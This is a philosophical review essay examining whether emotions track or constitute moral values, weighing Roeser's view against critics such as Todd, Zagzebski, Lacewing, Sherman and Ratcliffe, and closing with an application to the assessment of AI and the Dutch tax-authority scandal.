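Philosophers with very different theories of value can agree that fear fits what is dangerous, because that claim leaves open whether the danger explains why fear fits or the reverse. In *Affective Engagement*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, Pál-Wallin (2025) argues that nobody can consistently accept both the view that emotions are fitting because they represent values accurately and the *fitting-attitude analysis* of value. On the first view, a thing's value explains why an emotion fits it, whereas on the fitting-attitude analysis, a thing is admirable because it is fitting to admire it.

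Emotions can track values if values explain why emotions are fitting, but they help to constitute values if fitting emotions explain the values. Similarly, an opinion poll can track which candidate the voters prefer, but only the election makes her mayor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* compares values, as robust realists understand them, to shape and size. A tennis ball looks spherical because it is roughly a sphere, and it would be one even if nobody looked. Mulligan's *From Appropriate Emotions to Values* (1998) describes two other ways to give emotions a central role. Dispositionalists identify a thing's value with its tendency to provoke emotions in certain people. Emotivists think that evaluations express emotions and are neither true nor false, so there are no values for emotions to track.

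Roeser claims only that emotions track moral truths. People who think emotions constitute values can also allow for mistakes, so her emphasis on fallibility does not distinguish her view from theirs. They can say, for example, that a joke is funny even if someone is too tired to laugh at it. Roeser can also accept Pelser's suggestion that we need emotions to form some evaluative *concepts*, since it would not follow that acts become shameful because people feel ashamed of them.

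### Todd on contestable values

Todd's chapter, *Relatively fitting emotions and apparently objective values* (2014), is about sentimentalists such as Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who explain values through fitting emotions. According to Seidman, Todd argues that sentimentalists cannot provide objective values because evaluative concepts are *essentially contestable*, and so whether an emotion fits always depends on the motivations, interests, goals and values of particular people or groups.

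Todd's *Fitting Attitudes And Essentially Contestable Concepts* (2012) gives a related argument in more detail. It begins with a well-known problem for the fitting-attitude analysis. Suppose a demon will cause me severe pain unless I prefer a saucer of mud. I have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but that does not make it valuable. Or suppose a rich and touchy friend will stop being generous if he suspects that I envy him. I have a good reason not to envy his possessions, but they may still be enviable. Defenders of the analysis have to exclude such reasons as the wrong kind.

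Todd objects that these examples work only because we have already decided that the mud is worthless and the possessions enviable. The analysis is meant to derive a thing's value from the attitudes that fit it, so it cannot use that value to decide which attitudes fit. He thinks non-evaluative facts cannot decide this either. Two people can agree about everything that happened, and both understand the word "courageous", yet disagree about whether an act was courageous and which features would make it so. What they count as fitting will then depend on their other values and interests.

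Todd thinks the analysis leads to relativism unless someone finds independent grounds for choosing between them. In his version, a thing has a certain value if and only if a speaker endorses some attitude to it, is able to have that attitude, and can give reasons for it based on the thing's non-evaluative properties. He also explains why values can seem independent of our attitudes. I may judge my friend's possessions to be "really" enviable while endorsing a refusal to envy them. Todd suggests that I am relying on a convention about what is enviable, or recognising features that would normally make me envious and should do so.

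This is a strong objection to anyone who wants to derive objective values from fitting emotions alone. It is weaker against Roeser, who does not define wrongness through fitting indignation. She can say that the act's wrongness determines whether indignation fits, and that people who understand the word "wrong" can still be mistaken about what is wrong. But Todd's argument makes it harder to know who is mistaken. If people's values shape what they find fitting, one group's indignation can't settle a dispute with another group that feels none.

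Todd's formula also has the unwelcome consequence that it can be true, relative to a racist, that a group of people is contemptible. The racist meets all three conditions if he endorses his contempt, is able to feel it, and cites the group's appearance or customs as his reasons. This does not refute relativism, but it shows why Roeser would rather defend the claim that the racist is mistaken.

### What fittingness may be relative to

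Morton asks how it can be rational to feel surprise at unlikely events when we know that some are bound to happen. He answers that surprise prompts us to look for explanations, which is often useful. Surprise can be useful even when it rests on a distorted view. Depending on her constitution, a person may have a better life if she thinks of her own death as very unlikely and is surprised when it approaches. Seidman concludes that Morton, like Todd, makes fittingness relative to the person. The example is less convincing if usefulness and fittingness are separate, since a comforting belief that one is unlikely to die does not make death unlikely.

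Jan Slaby and Philipp Wüschner go further, describing emotions as "forms of active comportment in and towards the world" rather than passive responses to it. They suggest that emotions and values partly constitute each other, and that emotional engagement "lets value manifest itself and become concrete". Seidman finds this suggestion tantalising but elusive. Part of the difficulty may be that "manifest itself" implies that emotions track values that already exist, whereas "become concrete" sounds more as if emotions help constitute them. Caring for a friend plausibly helps create the value of the friendship, but it is less plausible that the injustice of a false conviction depends on anyone's emotional engagement.

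More recent work differs on what fittingness is relative to. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson connect values such as the funny and the shameful to emotions they regard as part of human nature. This would make those values relative to human beings in general rather than to each person or group, though they would still depend on our responses. Pál-Wallin makes fittingness relative to the individual. He thinks that emotions express our cares and commitments, and that we therefore have to consider a person's whole evaluative outlook to determine whether her emotion is fitting. He also reports Selim Berker's 2022 argument that fittingness is a normative category of its own, which we cannot explain in terms of what is good or what we ought to do. That argument is about what kind of relation fittingness is, so someone who accepts it could still think that what fits varies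 from person to person.

Roeser can accept some relativity. A widow's grief may fit her husband's death when the same grief in a stranger would not, because fittingness here depends on the mourner's relationship to the dead man. Everyone can agree about this, including the stranger. A problem arises if fittingness also depends on a person's values, whatever those values are, because indifference to injustice would then be fitting for someone who does not care about justice.

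### Whether Roeser needs realism

Sven Nyholm thinks Roeser can avoid much of this dispute (*In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*). He finds two ideas in her work, that emotions "point" us towards our values and that they perceive moral aspects of the world, and argues that she needs only the first. Emotions make our values clear to us, and ethical reasoning should take all our values into account, so we should consult our emotions when reasoning about ethics.

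Nyholm argues that the perceptual idea is too controversial to build on, but not that it is false. In a survey of users of the website PhilPapers, 56.4% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but Nyholm points out that many prominent realists would not accept Roeser's version. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon, for example, hold that we learn moral truths through reasoning, not by perceiving any part of reality.

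Roeser replies that the dismissive remarks Nyholm quotes from other philosophers contain no arguments, and she names several realists whose views are close to hers, including Dancy. She grants that her account of moral knowledge can stand without realism but thinks realism makes her position stronger. She compares the racist in her example, who reasons coherently from a false premise, to a scientist who reasons coherently from false data.

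Nyholm's argument shows that we should consult our emotions, but not that the values they point to are good. If most people in a town care little about its poorest district, their emotions will accurately reveal that indifference. A realist like Parfit could still use argument to criticise them, so Roeser could stop claiming that we *perceive* moral facts and still say that the town is wrong. If Todd's relativism were true of injustice as well as envy, she could say only that the town's indifference does not fit her own values, or those of people who share them.

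## How emotions mislead and how they can be corrected

Anyone who calls emotions a fallible source of knowledge has to explain how we can tell good emotions from bad ones. Hayenhjelm doubts that Roeser can do this, because she cannot see how there could be an objective standard of right and wrong without general principles. Roeser answers that the moral truths themselves are the standard, and that rationalists also have to check their moral beliefs with fallible faculties.

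This explains what makes an emotion correct, but not how we could find out whether it is. Roeser proposes checking moral emotions using other moral emotions, which is like checking one thermometer against another. If the two disagree, the temperature of the room determines which is right, but someone who has only the thermometers cannot use it to choose between them.

### Zagzebski on trusting one's emotions

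Zagzebski argues in her chapter, "Emotional Self-Trust", that this kind of circle is no reason to give up on emotions. According to Seidman and Isife, her argument is roughly as follows.

1. An emotion is justified if it fits its object. In Isife's example, a man who laughs heartily while trapped in a burning car has an emotion that does not fit.
2. Whether an emotion fits is not just a matter of whether certain beliefs are true. We therefore cannot justify our emotions by our beliefs alone, and have to rely partly on other emotions.
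3. This is circular, but so is any justification of our other faculties. We can only check our eyesight by looking again, or by using touch, memory and other people's reports, all of which we could question too.
4. With those other faculties, the rational response is to trust them to begin with and to look conscientiously for mistakes.
5. The same response is rational with emotions.

The fourth step requires some way to notice mistakes. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, says we notice them through dissonance, a conflict among our own states of mind. For example, she gives up her apparent memory of turning off the sprinklers when she hears them come on. An emotion can likewise conflict with a belief, a perception or another emotion. She thinks our only ultimate test of any conscious state is whether it survives conscientious reflection on all our conscious states, now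 and in the future.

Four reviewers of Zagzebski's book on epistemic authority objected that there is more than one way to end a conflict. A father who cannot bear to believe that his son has died in a war could restore harmony by rejecting all the evidence of the death. Zagzebski replies that the father would not be conscientious, because he would be trying to keep his belief rather than to find the truth. He would also have to keep inventing reasons to distrust every new source.

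The son's continued absence constantly challenges the father's belief, but a mistaken moral emotion may go largely unchallenged. The philosopher Peter Goldie observed that frightened people unknowingly look for features that would justify their fear, and contempt probably works the same way. A man who despises an ethnic group may notice only the behaviour that seems to deserve contempt, and his neighbours may agree with him. Zagzebski accepts that prejudiced people often miss their prejudices even when they reflect as carefully as they can. Her remedy is to trust others as well as oneself, including people in other communities, since outsiders are the ones who most often expose a community's biases.

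But outsiders have biases too. John Cottingham objected that historical accidents have shaped the moral sensibilities of the authorities we might consult. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, calls this a serious danger but sees no better option than trusting the wisest people we can identify, such as Socrates and the Buddha.

Her argument shows at most that trusting our emotions is reasonable, not that they are reliable. In *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, she writes that passing the test "does not demonstrate the reliability of our faculties", and that only a very confused person would expect a non-circular test. She also agrees with two critics that she has not refuted radical scepticism, only argued that it is less rational than self-trust.

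This gives Roeser a good answer to anyone who rejects emotions because checking them is circular, since the same reasoning would count against eyesight. But emotions track moral truths only if they are usually right about them, and reasonable trust doesn't establish that, because a person could reasonably trust a faculty that mostly misled her. The comparison with eyesight also assumes that we cannot avoid relying on our emotions, but the Stoics thought a wise person could do without most of them. Roeser's best reply is to point to Damasio's patients, whose judgment of concrete situations failed along with their emotions.

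### Emotions we hide from ourselves

Zagzebski's test covers conscious states, but people are often unaware of what they feel. In *Emotions and the Virtues of Self-Understanding*, Michael Lacewing explains how this happens. He assumes, as Roeser does, that emotions are an important source of intuitions about what we have reason to do and feel. But guilt, shame, envy, fear and anxiety are painful, and the wish to avoid the pain can set off *defence mechanisms*, unconscious processes that distort a person's understanding of what she feels and why. She then also misunderstands the situation she is responding to, including what it morally requires of her.

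Suppose a scientist envies a colleague's success but cannot admit it to himself. He comes to see her as a shameless self-promoter and feels indignant. His indignation is sincere and fits everything he believes about her, so he could reflect on it for a long time without finding any conflict. Only his envy would have made him suspicious, and the defence mechanism has hidden it from him.

Lacewing thinks close relationships can help. If someone knows about the scientist's envy and still loves him, he learns that envy does not make him unlovable, and he has less need to hide it. He can then develop the courage to accept painful emotions, and enough self-compassion that these emotions no longer destroy his self-respect, which makes them easier to bear. Lacewing places this courage and self-compassion on the border between ethical and intellectual virtues, because a person needs them to know what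 she feels.

If Lacewing is right, Roeser's suggestion that we correct emotions with other emotions needs some refinement. One of her examples is shame at one's own envy. The scientist cannot be ashamed of envy he does not know about, and because shame is painful, the prospect of it may keep the envy hidden from him. He may need to be gentle with himself before he can be self-critical. Even then, a friend can help only if she sees the colleague more fairly than he does. A friend who also resented the colleague might confirm the scientist's mistake, even if she loved him.

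### Guilt without fault

Nancy Sherman writes about soldiers who are painfully aware of their feelings but judge themselves too harshly. *Recovering Lost Goodness* (Sherman, 2014), a journal article on the same theme as her chapter, describes Captain John Prior, an American officer in Iraq who approved a replacement battery for an armoured vehicle on his engineers' advice. The battery had the right voltage but the wrong amperage. When someone turned on the ignition, the vehicle's gun fired and killed a young private. Nobody had foreseen this, and a long investigation traced the misfire to the battery. Prior knew he was not to blame but still felt guilty several years later.

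Sherman thinks that such guilt can be admirable even though it does not fit, because it is a way of taking responsibility. She also suggests that guilt sometimes masks shame, and that Prior's shame might fit because he had fallen short of his ideal of a commander who keeps his soldiers safe, even though he had not been negligent. So a person may have to work out which emotion she is feeling before asking whether it fits.

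Another soldier Sherman discusses, Tom Fiebrandt, was a young sergeant who gathered intelligence for a unit in Tal Afar. While he was away on compulsory leave, a bomb killed a close friend and two others during a mission he had not known about, on a road he would have warned them to avoid. He wondered whether he was like a homeowner who never gets round to fencing his pool and then finds a drowned child in it, or like a police officer who might have had useful information but was off duty. Three or four months later, while deciding whether to re-enlist, he realised he had been expecting himself to know everything and be everywhere.

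Brady has argued that recalcitrant emotions waste our attention on questions we have already answered. Sherman replies that for people like Fiebrandt the question is still open, and that guilt can be part of working out where one's responsibility ends. This is an important reason to use emotions in moral inquiry, since even a mistaken emotion can lead someone to a better judgment. But Sherman's reply gives less support to the claim that emotions track moral truths, because Fiebrandt reached the truth by overcoming his guilt, with the help of the facts and an argument that his expectations were absurd.

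He also needed what Sherman calls *self-empathy*. A person with self-empathy looks back at her earlier self from the outside, with some goodwill, while still feeling a little of what she felt then. This is more than being kind to oneself, but it stops short of reliving the event, which could repeat the trauma. She may learn to do this from a therapist's empathy, or by first feeling empathy for others, as when a rape victim in a support group recognises her own experience in someone else's. She can then more easily see that she could have acted differently without concluding that she should have.

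But goodwill towards oneself would also comfort an officer who *had* been negligent. Sherman describes self-empathy as a counterweight to overly harsh self-judgment, but we first have to know that the judgment is too harsh. In Prior's case, the investigation helped to settle this. Major Jeffrey Hall's case is harder. After an American attack killed three members of an Iraqi family, Hall had orders to give the surviving relatives $750, and he could only get them death certificates stamped "ENEMY". He felt that his command had betrayed him and had forced him to betray the family. No technical investigation could establish how far he was right to be ashamed of carrying out those orders.

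### Existential despair

The soldiers and the scientist can correct one emotion with the help of others. Matthew Ratcliffe's chapter, "Evaluating Existential Despair", is about a condition that affects nearly all of a person's emotions at once. She becomes acutely aware that she will die, she feels emotionally numb, and nothing seems to matter.

Ratcliffe takes his main example from *A Confession*, Leo Tolstoy's memoir of his own despair. Tolstoy tells of a traveller who flees from a beast into a well and finds a dragon at the bottom. The traveller clings to a twig that two mice are gnawing, and consoles himself by licking honey from its leaves. With the dragon and the mice in view, the honey no longer tasted sweet to Tolstoy.

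Ratcliffe asks what grounds people who are not in despair have for calling it a failure to perceive value rather than a discovery that there is none. According to Seidman, Ratcliffe considers and rejects several arguments. One is that despair is bad for us, but Isife reports Ratcliffe's view that a biologically undesirable state could still be accurate. Roeser also cannot appeal to the fact that most people find life worthwhile, because she does not treat agreement as proof.

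Zagzebski's test does not settle the matter either. The sufferer may feel no dissonance, because his belief that nothing matters agrees with his lack of feeling. He can trust his despair just as other people trust their enthusiasm, and explain their enthusiasm by saying that everyday life distracts them from death. Zagzebski would tell him that trusting his own emotions commits him to some trust in theirs, but the same reasoning commits them to some trust in his despair.

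Ratcliffe ends by shifting the burden of proof and asking why death should make our activities pointless. The sufferer may reason that his projects cannot matter because he will not be there. This makes some sense for people who think of their lives in isolation, and Ratcliffe notes that people in despair are often lonely and self-absorbed. It is much less convincing for people whose projects involve others, such as a teacher whose pupils will still benefit from being able to read after her death.

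This is a good reason to doubt the step from mortality to pointlessness, but it does not prove the sufferer wrong, since loneliness may explain his despair without discrediting it. Isife says at one point that Ratcliffe considers despair an inaccurate appraisal of human life, but a line Isife quotes from the chapter is more cautious: people who have never been in despair cannot "maintain, with confidence, that it amounts to an entirely erroneous evaluation of human life". Tolstoy responded to his despair by embracing a religious tradition he had dismissed as irrational, and Preston-Roedder defends this response in *Living with absurdity*. But recovering from despair does not show that the despair was mistaken.

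Despair is therefore the hardest case for anyone who thinks that emotions reveal value. Roeser could reply that emotions only *typically* track moral truths, and that despair is an exception, just as blindness is an exception to the rule that people can see. But a blind man has independent evidence that he is missing something, because he can touch the chair that a sighted person tells him is there. If despair has deadened someone's emotions, he has no second way to detect the value that others say is there. Roeser can still challenge his argument from mortality, but she would be relying on reasoning where she usually relies on emotion.

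### Deliberation, art and education

The corrections Roeser herself proposes are better suited to more ordinary mistakes. She recommends deliberating with people who see things differently, and she wants laypeople to take part in decisions about risk. Hayenhjelm objects that a single person with excellent emotional and rational capacities could supply all the moral insight needed, and that the better reasons for including laypeople are democratic. Roeser agrees that in theory one person could grasp the moral truths, but thinks everyone overlooks something in practice. People living near a planned incinerator, for example, may notice an unfairness that the engineers missed. She also accepts the democratic reasons.

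Hayenhjelm also points out that when a case is distant or abstract, its description influences what strikes us as morally important. A councillor may feel nothing when reading only about "acceptable emissions" but a great deal when reading about a child with asthma. Roeser concedes that emotions are not equally reliable in abstract and concrete cases, but replies that abstraction can also make us lose sight of how events affect people. Deliberation can help if those affected get to describe the situation themselves.

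She also recommends art that engages with risky technologies. Steinert replies that art refines people's emotions only if they encounter it in the right setting, and he asks how people could cultivate their emotions more generally. He suggests teaching emotional sensitivity in night schools or in the regular curriculum. Roeser agrees that art can distort and manipulate, and that people need settings in which they can reflect critically on both the work and their reactions. She compares cultivating emotions to Aristotle's idea that we acquire virtues by habit. She wants this cultivation to be part of the whole curriculum, including medicine, economics and technology, rather than only a separate subject.

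But habit can instil bad emotions as easily as good ones. A racist community also teaches its children whom to fear and whom to pity. Cultivating emotions may still matter more than Roeser's reply suggests. Harrison argues that being reliable is not enough for an emotion to justify a belief, and that the best explanation of how emotions justify beliefs appeals to learned competences. If so, education would be part of what allows an emotion to justify a belief, as well as a way of preventing mistakes. We would still need to know which kinds of education make emotions more accurate, and we would have to rely partly on our own emotions to judge that.

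Danielsen and Roeser (2025) apply these ideas to artificial intelligence in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*. They cite *Emotion and Value*, among other works, for the claim that emotions can indicate important moral values, a modest claim that most of the volume's contributors could accept. They argue that important human values arise from human needs, and emotions from those values. They think AI systems lack such needs and so cannot genuinely reason according to human values. They discuss a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities used an automated system that put families with dual citizenship and non-Western immigrant backgrounds under extra scrutiny. The authorities then demanded enormous repayments from these families over tiny mistakes. Danielsen and Roeser think compassion could have alerted people to the injustice, though they acknowledge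 that emotions can themselves be racist and need critical reflection. They also argue that art can help people judge the risks of AI. Their example is an audio play by Toril Johannesen about a scientist who looks forward to technology replacing individual eyesight, so that everyone sees the same calculated world. A listener who finds this frightening may realise how much she values her own point of view, but she will need other evidence to judge how likely such a future is.
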